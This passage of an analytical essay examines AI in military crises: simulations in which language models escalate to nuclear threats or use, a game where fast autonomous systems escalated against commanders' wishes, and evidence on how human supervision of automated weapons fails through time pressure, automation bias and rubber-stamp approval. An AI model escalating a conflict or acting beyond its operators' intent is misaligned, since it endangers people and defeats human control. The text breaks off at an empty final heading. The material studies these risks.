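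Their games suggest that a model given an explicit goal may escalate when it otherwise would not. However, they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying the goal and the form of the moves separately. Until someone does this, Payne's 95% cannot be attributed to the models alone.

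The rules can't explain everything either. Under the same scoring in Payne's scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that the cause is the models' training data. Writers on nuclear strategy have written far more about threats and resolve than about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it against the alternatives. Panda and Reddie add that games between models show how models behave but reveal little about how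 people would manage a nuclear crisis.

### Why 95% and 2% can both be right

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions instead of having them play through a crisis. Two of the researchers had also worked on the CSIS wargame. The benchmark used 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes, and they asked each model every question five times. The models chose from fixed options, so the researchers could compare about 380,000 answers directly.

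Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the escalation questions. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of answers threatened it. Nuclear use occurred in 95% of Payne's games, but each game involved many decisions. The games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include at least one.

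Counting decisions instead of games narrows the gap. According to the LessWrong critique, Payne's own figures show that even the most aggressive model chose a tactical nuclear strike or something more severe in at most 11% of its actions. At that rate, about 97% of games with 31 choices would include at least one such action. Both calculations treat choices as independent, although one nuclear strike actually makes another more likely. But they show how a fairly uncommon choice can appear in almost every game. The remaining difference between 2% and 11% could come from the scoring, the accidents, the models or the presence of an opponent who retaliates.

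The answers in the benchmark were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions it chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear option in others. Averaged across models, about 31% of answers involved threatening or using nuclear weapons when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference between countries may reflect real differences in doctrine. Models that advised China often mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

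A consistent model is not necessarily safe. Gemini's answers to the escalation questions were the most consistent, but they also included nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. If a model's advice changes when someone repeats the question, users may notice that it is unreliable. A consistent tendency towards escalation would be harder to notice, and repeating the question would seem to confirm the advice.

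The language used can also change the result. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the paper's findings, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. Two governments that consulted the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

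However, fixed options leave out much of what a diplomat would suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario.

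### What the simulations can establish

A single clear example from a simulation can disprove a general assurance. The ring trick used against KataGo showed that a program far better than any human player can still have a glaring weakness that opponents can exploit. RAND's game likewise showed that fast autonomous systems can escalate a conflict against their commanders' wishes, at least under its rules.

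Estimating how often such things would happen in war also requires knowing how often crises start, and Payne's games provide no information about that because they all started in a nuclear crisis. The yearly probability of nuclear use in a crisis like his is the probability that one starts that year multiplied by the probability that it then leads to nuclear use. If the first is 1%, Payne's 95% for the second gives just under 1% a year, while 5% would give 0.05%. Changing the rules of the games may shift the result by that much or more, and thousands of extra runs under the same rules would not show which rules best resemble a real crisis.

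Human caution helps only where a person still has a decision to make, so keeping people in charge may not be enough to prevent escalation. CSIS's human players looked for diplomatic ways out, while Payne's models refused every concession. But people were also in charge in RAND's game, and it still escalated by accident because they had given fast machines permission to act.

Findings conflict more sharply on whether rivals are safer when they know more about each other. In the CSIS game, players who knew the extent of their rival's AI responded with more restraint in the final round. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible and believed each other's threats, yet they escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. The attacks on KataGo are another reason for caution about openness, since unlimited practice against the program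 allowed researchers to defeat it.

Governments can partly avoid this problem by choosing what to disclose. CSIS's players knew how widely their rival used AI but not how its software worked, which is too little information to train an adversarial policy. Two governments could tell each other which weapons may fire without approval, and in which areas, while keeping the software secret. This would reduce dangerous guesswork about when the other side's weapons will fire, but each side would still have to decide whether to believe the other.

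## How much time a human supervisor needs

How long a supervisor has to stop a mistaken attack depends partly on how early the weapon's sensors detect a target. On a warship, the curve of the Earth limits that time, because it hides a low-flying missile until the missile is quite close. RF Essentials gives the formula for the distance at which a radar first sees such a missile. In ordinary weather it comes to about

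*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *d* is the distance in kilometres, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 15 metres above the water first sees a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 kilometres. At 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives 36 seconds later. At 280 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it takes about 90 seconds. Doubling the radar's height to 30 metres would add less than 7 kilometres, or about 9 seconds against the faster missile.

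The crew can't use all of this time to decide. The ship first has to establish a track, which means confirming that the radar echoes come from a real object and working out where it is heading. The interceptor then needs time to reach the missile. The table below assumes that the interceptor averages 700 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. It allows 10 seconds for tracking and launch preparations, which is the reaction time Boord and Hoffman use in a worked example in *Missile Defense Problem*. It also allows 5 seconds to see that a first interceptor has missed and to launch another.

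| | Missile at 700 m/s | Missile at 280 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first radar contact to impact | 36 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Latest launch for a single shot, after first contact | 30 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Left for a person, with one shot | 20 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Left for a person, with time for a second shot | 4 seconds | 58 seconds |

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), written by engineers who helped develop the U.S. Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, puts the typical time for a manual decision at 15 seconds. In its example, a missile flying at about 930 metres per second reaches the ship 20 seconds after crossing the horizon. The paper concludes that a person cannot approve each shot in such a case.

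Waiting for approval may also mean the ship gets one fewer shot. If each interceptor independently has an 80% chance of success, a missile gets past one interceptor 20% of the time, past two 4% and past three 0.8%. In the table, a 15-second decision leaves time for only one shot at the faster missile instead of two, so the chance that it gets through rises from 4% to 20%. Prengaman and colleagues say a ship typically needs three attempts at each missile, counting decoys and guns as well as interceptors.

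The slower missile leaves enough time in theory, but a crew can easily waste it. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to the timeline in Station HYPO, the crew had about two minutes before the first missile hit. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. With a minute left, the officer in charge of weapons let the crew put the ship's close-in gun on standby. A lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to that officer.

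On land, the time is often shorter. Residents of Sderot, an Israeli town close to Gaza, have about 15 seconds to reach shelter after a rocket warning. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres arrives in less than a second, so the systems that shoot down such grenades have to fire automatically. Small drones are slower, and the time depends mostly on how far away they are when detected. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 108 seconds to arrive from 3 kilometres away and 36 seconds from 1 kilometre.

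### From noticing to stopping

To intervene, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and then the machine has to respond. Scharre does not say how long each step takes, but experiments provide some figures, mostly from civilian tasks.

The longer a person watches a machine that rarely fails, the harder it becomes to notice a failure. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for Britain's Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In his experiment, published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps, and were asked to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did slightly worse after that. Supervising a weapon in combat is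 less dull than watching a dial, but much of military service is spent waiting for an attack that doesn't come.

An alarm can help people notice a problem, but they may ignore it, as Knight Capital's staff did with their warning emails. Even with a good alarm, people still have to work out what has gone wrong. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 quickly noticed that they had lost their speed readings but still misread what the aircraft was doing.

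People understand a situation less well when a machine has been handling it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated navigation task and a computer that gave advice or made the decisions itself. When the computer failed, participants who had left everything to it took longer to decide what to do. They had noticed much the same information as the others but understood less of what it meant. Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 among 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, but many had trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without the map display.

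Research on automated driving provides the most measurements of how long people need to take back control. A 2019 review by Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, although study averages ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or other device. Some people also take much longer than the average. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at motorway speed, with no emergency, the times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26.

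Those times measure how soon drivers take the controls, but driving well takes longer. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In an earlier experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. With the shorter warning, drivers reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Time pressure can therefore make an intervention faster but less reliable.

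A trained weapon crew should respond faster than an ordinary driver. But a driver who looks up sees the road, while a weapon's supervisor sees symbols on a screen and has to judge whether they are correct. People decide quickly only when the choice is simple. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, and its designers assume that pilots will start to respond within 5 seconds. The pilots don't have to diagnose anything in that time, but a supervisor who suspects that a weapon is attacking the wrong target has to work out whether it is.

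The last delay is the machine's own. A satellite link may add a second or more in each direction, and jamming can block the order entirely. A crew can destroy some interceptors in flight but cannot recall a shell once it has been fired.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Having enough time is of little use if the supervisor accepts the machine's proposals without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Experiments have found both this and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it would help.

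Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as showing enemies and half as showing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

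When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. Participants had no time limit, so time pressure was not the cause. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. A machine that gave its opinion in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanlike robot.

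Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble real military targeting and that the participants lacked relevant expertise. The participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they had no direct way to discover that the advice was worthless. Soldiers may also never learn whether they were right after a distant strike.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its shape. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, and people rarely change an answer that the adviser supports, so participants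 probably changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after hearing from the AI system. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which people learn enough to be impressed by AI before they learn its limits. However, these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so a lower rate isn't always better. In practice rounds without time pressure, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing, so accepting advice was unlikely to make them less accurate.

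A later version of the experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) estimates that the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI system about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had completed its testing. These results suggest that military education can reduce automation bias, but they don't isolate its effect, because the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, had more experience of AI and volunteered for a little course credit. They were also much better at the task, although the estimate adjusts for this. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

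Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure appears to include people who were already right and kept their answer. It is a share of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. If every "rejection" had meant sticking to a wrong answer, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine in ten of the trials with correct advice, but in practice rounds they were right 77% of the time.

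*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of distrust. Researchers built a replica of a real military targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a researcher who worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross similarly reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system.

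Differences between the participants could explain the conflicting results. Holbrook's participants doubted their own memory and had little other information, whereas the Israeli personnel had military experience and could weigh the harm to civilians. People may defer more when they feel less competent than the machine, and less when they understand the task and fear the consequences. But the Israeli results do not prove that soldiers check machines enough, because people may trust a machine less than they trust an intelligence officer and still trust it too much.

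Explanations of the machine's reasoning reduced aversion in the Israeli experiments, but they could do harm if the machine is wrong. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Reliability can also encourage misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. As a weapon's software improves, its supervisors may therefore become less likely to catch the remaining errors.

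In all of these experiments, people accepted or rejected advice. Nobody had to stop a weapon that was already attacking, and nobody was in danger. Real danger could make people more careful, but it could also make them less able to think.

### When approval becomes a formality

A person who approves one attack an hour can look at the evidence each time, but someone who receives a request every few seconds has to skip most of it. Suppose each drone in a group asks for approval at random times, once every 4 minutes on average, and the operator needs 15 seconds for each decision. With 8 drones, the operator is busy half the time and a request waits about 7 seconds on average. The average wait rises to about 22 seconds with 12 drones and almost 2 minutes with 15. With 16, the operator has no spare time and the queue keeps growing.

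The operator could clear the queue by spending 5 seconds on each request instead of 15. Each drone would still need a person's approval, but each request would get a third as much checking. Commanders who judge performance by attacks per hour may see this as an improvement.

Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested such limits in 2007 with 42 U.S. Navy personnel. In a simulation, each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than 70% of the time. The drone operator in the example passes that level at 12 drones. The limit for another weapon would depend on how often it needs attention and how hard each decision is.

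Armed forces have strong reasons to push that limit. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI tool that helps to find targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed only 20 people for this, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. If the output was the same, each person was responsible for at least 100 times as much of it. Software had taken over much of the work, which left fewer people to notice its mistakes.

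The best-known allegation that people approved a system's targets as a formality concerns Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers had sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds is probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. On either account, how quickly and carefully officers checked targets depended on people's choices as well as on the software.

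An article in War on the Rocks suggests more generally that if an institution rewards speed and volume, software will narrow the options long before a commander realises that anyone has made a choice. The commander can then carefully consider every option on the screen and still miss a better one that the software left out.

Supervising weapons is even harder for someone who is also doing another job. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses drones that accompany a crewed fighter and suggest targets to its pilot. If the software wrongly lists a civilian aircraft as a threat, a pilot in combat may overlook the error among many correct suggestions.

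Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further and claims that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions". The evidence does not support so broad a claim, since some soldiers distrust machines and some weapons leave their crews plenty of time. The claim is more convincing when one person supervises many fast weapons at once.

### Petrov's doubt

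The most famous example of a person overruling a machine comes from the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

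Petrov had several minutes, since the missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive. He could also consider information beyond the satellite data. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He distrusted the system, which had only recently entered service, and the ground radars did not confirm the launches. Even so, he later said he had never been certain the alarm was false.

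A supervisor with 4 seconds could not have gone through that reasoning. The supervisor of a ship's gun also has fewer clues that an alarm is false, because a single missile is a plausible attack. And one case cannot show how often people resist a false alarm. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and most of what the public knows about Petrov's thinking comes from interviews he gave years later. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports evidence of automation bias from a survey experiment that put participants in a similar position with an AI system as their adviser.

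### When a veto does harm

Supporters of automatic defences argue that a hurried human veto can be worse than none. Whether it is depends on what share of the alarms are real. Suppose that a person with a few seconds to decide stops 80% of attacks on wrong targets but also mistakenly blocks 1% of attacks on real missiles. In a major battle, perhaps 999 of 1,000 alarms are real. The veto would then prevent about one wrong attack and let about ten missiles through. On a peacetime patrol through busy waters, perhaps only 10 of 1,000 alarms are real. The same person would then prevent 792 wrong attacks, with about a 10% chance of letting a missile through.

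These numbers are invented, but they show why the same crew might sensibly switch to automatic fire in battle and require approval on patrol. The consequences of each error also matter, because either a missile that gets through or an attack on an airliner may kill hundreds of people.

Human approval can even make a system less safe if its designers rely on it. Prengaman and colleagues list how often the ship-defence system is allowed to act on a false target, such as a radar echo from the sea. The exact rates are secret, but false recommendations to the crew are allowed 100 times as often as false automatic missile launches. A crew that approved every recommendation could therefore fire at false targets far more often than designers would accept from the automatic mode.

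A civil aviation accident shows how human intervention can make matters worse. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller, unaware of this, had told them to descend. They followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed their collision-avoidance systems.

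In the ship-defence system, people can exercise judgment before an attack. Officers set rules for different areas around the ship, including which weapons may fire automatically and the level of certainty required. One example rule in the article allows automatic fire at unidentified aircraft or missiles flying at 500 knots or more. Officers can add limits on the object's altitude and distance, and in a dangerous situation they can accept a higher risk of error for a faster response.

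Setting such rules takes minutes or hours rather than seconds, but officers have to judge in advance whether an attack is likely. If they are too quick to expect one, the ship may fire automatically at a harmless aircraft. The Stark's crew made the opposite mistake by not expecting an Iraqi aircraft to attack them, and their gun was not ready to fire automatically when the missiles came.

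## Accidents with automated air defences

Air defences have the longest combat record of any automated weapons. Their worst accidents have killed friendly aircrews and hundreds of airline passengers, and official investigators have reconstructed some of these accidents to the second. In most of them a person ordered or approved the shot, so they are better evidence of how people and fast machines fail together than of how a weapon behaves unsupervised.

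### How aircraft identify themselves

Radar can show where an object is and how fast it is moving, but usually not whose it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) partly solves this problem. A ship or battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. The system has several modes. Mode 1 is an unencrypted military code, Mode 4 is encrypted so that an enemy cannot easily imitate it, and airliners use Mode 3, which military aircraft can also use.

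Despite its name, IFF can confirm only that an aircraft is friendly. One that doesn't reply may be hostile, but it may also be neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder. A missing reply is weaker evidence of a threat when many friendly aircraft are in the air. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas defended by Patriot batteries. If friendly aircraft had failed to answer a query on one sortie in 1,000, there would have been 41 such failures, compared with nine missiles. A crew therefore needs other evidence, such as how the object is flying.

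### The British Tornado

Patriot is a U.S. Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and received no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

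The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors, some of them technical. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the system before departure, and the navigator had checked his switches in flight. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. A Mode 1 reply might also have prevented it, but the battery had not loaded the codes.

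Organisational factors also contributed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, but the word refers to the battery's isolation. The crew launched the missile themselves. Scharre, who dates the accident a day later, likewise describes the battery as semi-autonomous.

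The crew had followed their rules. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The inquiry judged that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they could have died waiting if the missile had been real. They also had almost no independent information with which to check the computer's classification, and a human check adds little without it.

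### A battery in automatic mode

Ten days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. Scharre gives the fullest account. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic attacks. On 2 April a battery's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference probably created the false track, possibly because the Army had arranged its radars unusually.

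The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was in automatic mode and fired immediately. The operator either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. Army investigators could not explain why the missile then hit the F/A-18. It may have failed to find the ballistic missile and then locked onto the aircraft with its own seeker.

In the Tornado case a person made the wrong decision, but in the F/A-18 case the operator may not have realised there was a decision to make. The standby order was supposed to put a person back in control, but combined with a forgotten mode setting, it turned a preparatory step into an order to fire. This is the kind of result normal accident theory would lead us to expect from an added safeguard.

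The official record neither confirms nor contradicts Scharre on the second battery's mode. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary describes Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq as "largely automatic" but does not give the mode in either case. The summary does confirm that one battery classified its target as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

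### What the crews had learned to trust

The Army psychologist John Hawley, who wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), studied Patriot crews and had more than 35 years of experience with air defences. Scharre quotes his earlier work on the accidents. An internal Army investigation criticised Patriot units for a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley described the result, in which the crew remained formally in charge but the computer made the decisions, as an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

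Hawley blamed this more on the Army than on individual soldiers. In his view, the Army had automated the crew's tasks without thinking hard enough about what people would then do, and had trained them in set drills that gave them little practice in judging unclear cases. Tests had shown years earlier that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, and operators who had learned this would have had a reason to hesitate.

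The Defense Science Board accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic protocol, but the war in Iraq involved few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. More control alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down already made the final decision to fire.

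### An American jet fires on a Patriot

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* recounts a third incident, between the two fatal ones, in which a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter attacked the radar in response. Press accounts at the time reported that the pilot of the aircraft, an F-16, fired a HARM anti-radar missile after receiving a warning that a radar had locked on. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board, in its one sentence on the incident, notes that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy one.

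This is one of the closest known cases to a loop in which one side's defensive reaction triggers the other's. The battery treated the aircraft as a possible threat, the aircraft's equipment treated the radar as a threat, and the pilot acted on the warning. The exchange could have continued, because the HARM was a real anti-radiation missile and the rules that led to the Tornado's destruction allowed Patriot crews to fire on such missiles in self-defence. If the battery had fired back, it would have looked to the pilot like proof that his first judgment was right.

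The incident was still a short exchange between two units of the same armed forces, and a person fired the only shot. Both units had the same commanders, who could investigate afterwards and warn other units. Two hostile forces would have had the same misleading signals but no shared commanders to do this.

### Two in eleven, or two in millions

Scharre reports that Patriots made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board counts eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The remaining two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% of all engagements were fratricides, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable.

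Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, which looks like a tiny rate. If each of the roughly 60 batteries could have observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million pairings of battery and aircraft, and about one in 1.2 million would have ended in fratricide. The real number of pairings is unknown, but the board put the number of possible observations in the millions.

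All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The risk per sortie is useful to a pilot planning a flight, but a crew looking at an alarm needs to know how often alarms are real, and the record on that measure was much worse. Nine out of ten ballistic missile alarms that led to a launch were correct. The only launch against a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it is consistent with the British finding that the classification rules should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

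### Iran Air Flight 655

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew misreported correct data from Aegis, a system that links a powerful radar to computers and weapons. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting small Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:47 GMT the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. It flew towards the ship along a recognised air route. About seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it, killing everyone on board.

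Investigators could compare the ship's data tapes with what its crew had reported. The table draws on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| | On the Aegis tapes | In the crew's report after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
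| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode 3 only, as an airliner would send | A military Mode 2 code as well |
| Identity | An unidentified aircraft | An F-14 fighter |

The misidentification began when an operator of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system saw a brief Mode 2 reply with a code that Iranian F-14s had used, and announced a fighter. He had to manually adjust the range from which his equipment accepted replies. He had selected the airliner as it left the airport, and he kept the original range for almost 90 seconds as the aircraft flew on. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals further than normal that day. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

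The altitude error is harder to explain. One operator repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. He may have confused altitude with range. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is convinced of one explanation unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. The captain's air defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the display in front of him. He said later that he had no reason to doubt people he knew were reliable. The figure of 7,800 feet may have been the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

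The captain knew of a possible threat for about four minutes, but for most of that time he was watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that equipment fell over in the control room. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. He had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off until the aircraft was about ten miles away, which left him less than a minute to decide.

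The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He put more weight on the airliner's course and its failure to answer repeated radio warnings. Its pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency.

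Another warship, USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was sending out no radar signals typical of a fighter. His job was easier because he was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading for him, but his judgment shows that the information available at the time allowed a different conclusion.

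The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired on Flight 655 if he had relied on its data alone. In the Tornado's case, less trust in the automation could have saved the aircraft, so a general rule to trust automation more, or less, would have prevented only one of the two accidents.

Even when a system works as designed, its design can make human error more likely. The large screens in the Vincennes' control room could not display altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a smaller console and say it aloud. The investigators recommended changing this and linking the IFF range to the selected aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents to flaws in how armed forces develop and buy software. In that view, errors that inquiries attribute to crews often begin with decisions that other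 people made years earlier.

The 1987 attack on the Stark, whose crew had failed to defend it, also influenced the decision. After that attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for the other side to shoot first. The new rules reduced the risk that a ship would fail to defend itself, but increased the risk that it would fire on something that posed no threat.

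The United States was investigating its own ship, and Iran did not provide the wreckage or the flight recorder. Crowe concluded that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. In 1992 he acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which the Pentagon had not told the public in 1988. The data tapes are much stronger evidence than the inquiry's judgments about blame.

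### A gun that fired at another ship's decoys

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an automatic gun on the frigate USS Jarrett hit a friendly ship, the battleship USS Missouri, according to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in that war. Iraq had fired an anti-ship missile at a group of allied warships, and the Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that reflect radar and can draw a missile away. The Jarrett was two or three miles from the Missouri, with its Phalanx gun in a mode that let it acquire targets automatically. The gun locked onto the chaff and fired, and four of its depleted uranium rounds struck the Missouri.

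The chaff had attracted a radar-guided weapon, as intended, and the Phalanx had attacked something that resembled a threat on radar. Tests of either ship alone could have missed this interaction, even though both ships belonged to the same navy and their designers could have consulted each other.

Early versions of the Phalanx fired about 50 rounds a second, so the four-round burst lasted less than a tenth of a second. A sailor could have prevented it by choosing a different mode beforehand, but could not have reacted in time to stop it once the gun started firing. The damage was slight because the burst was short and the battleship was armoured.

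### USS Gettysburg

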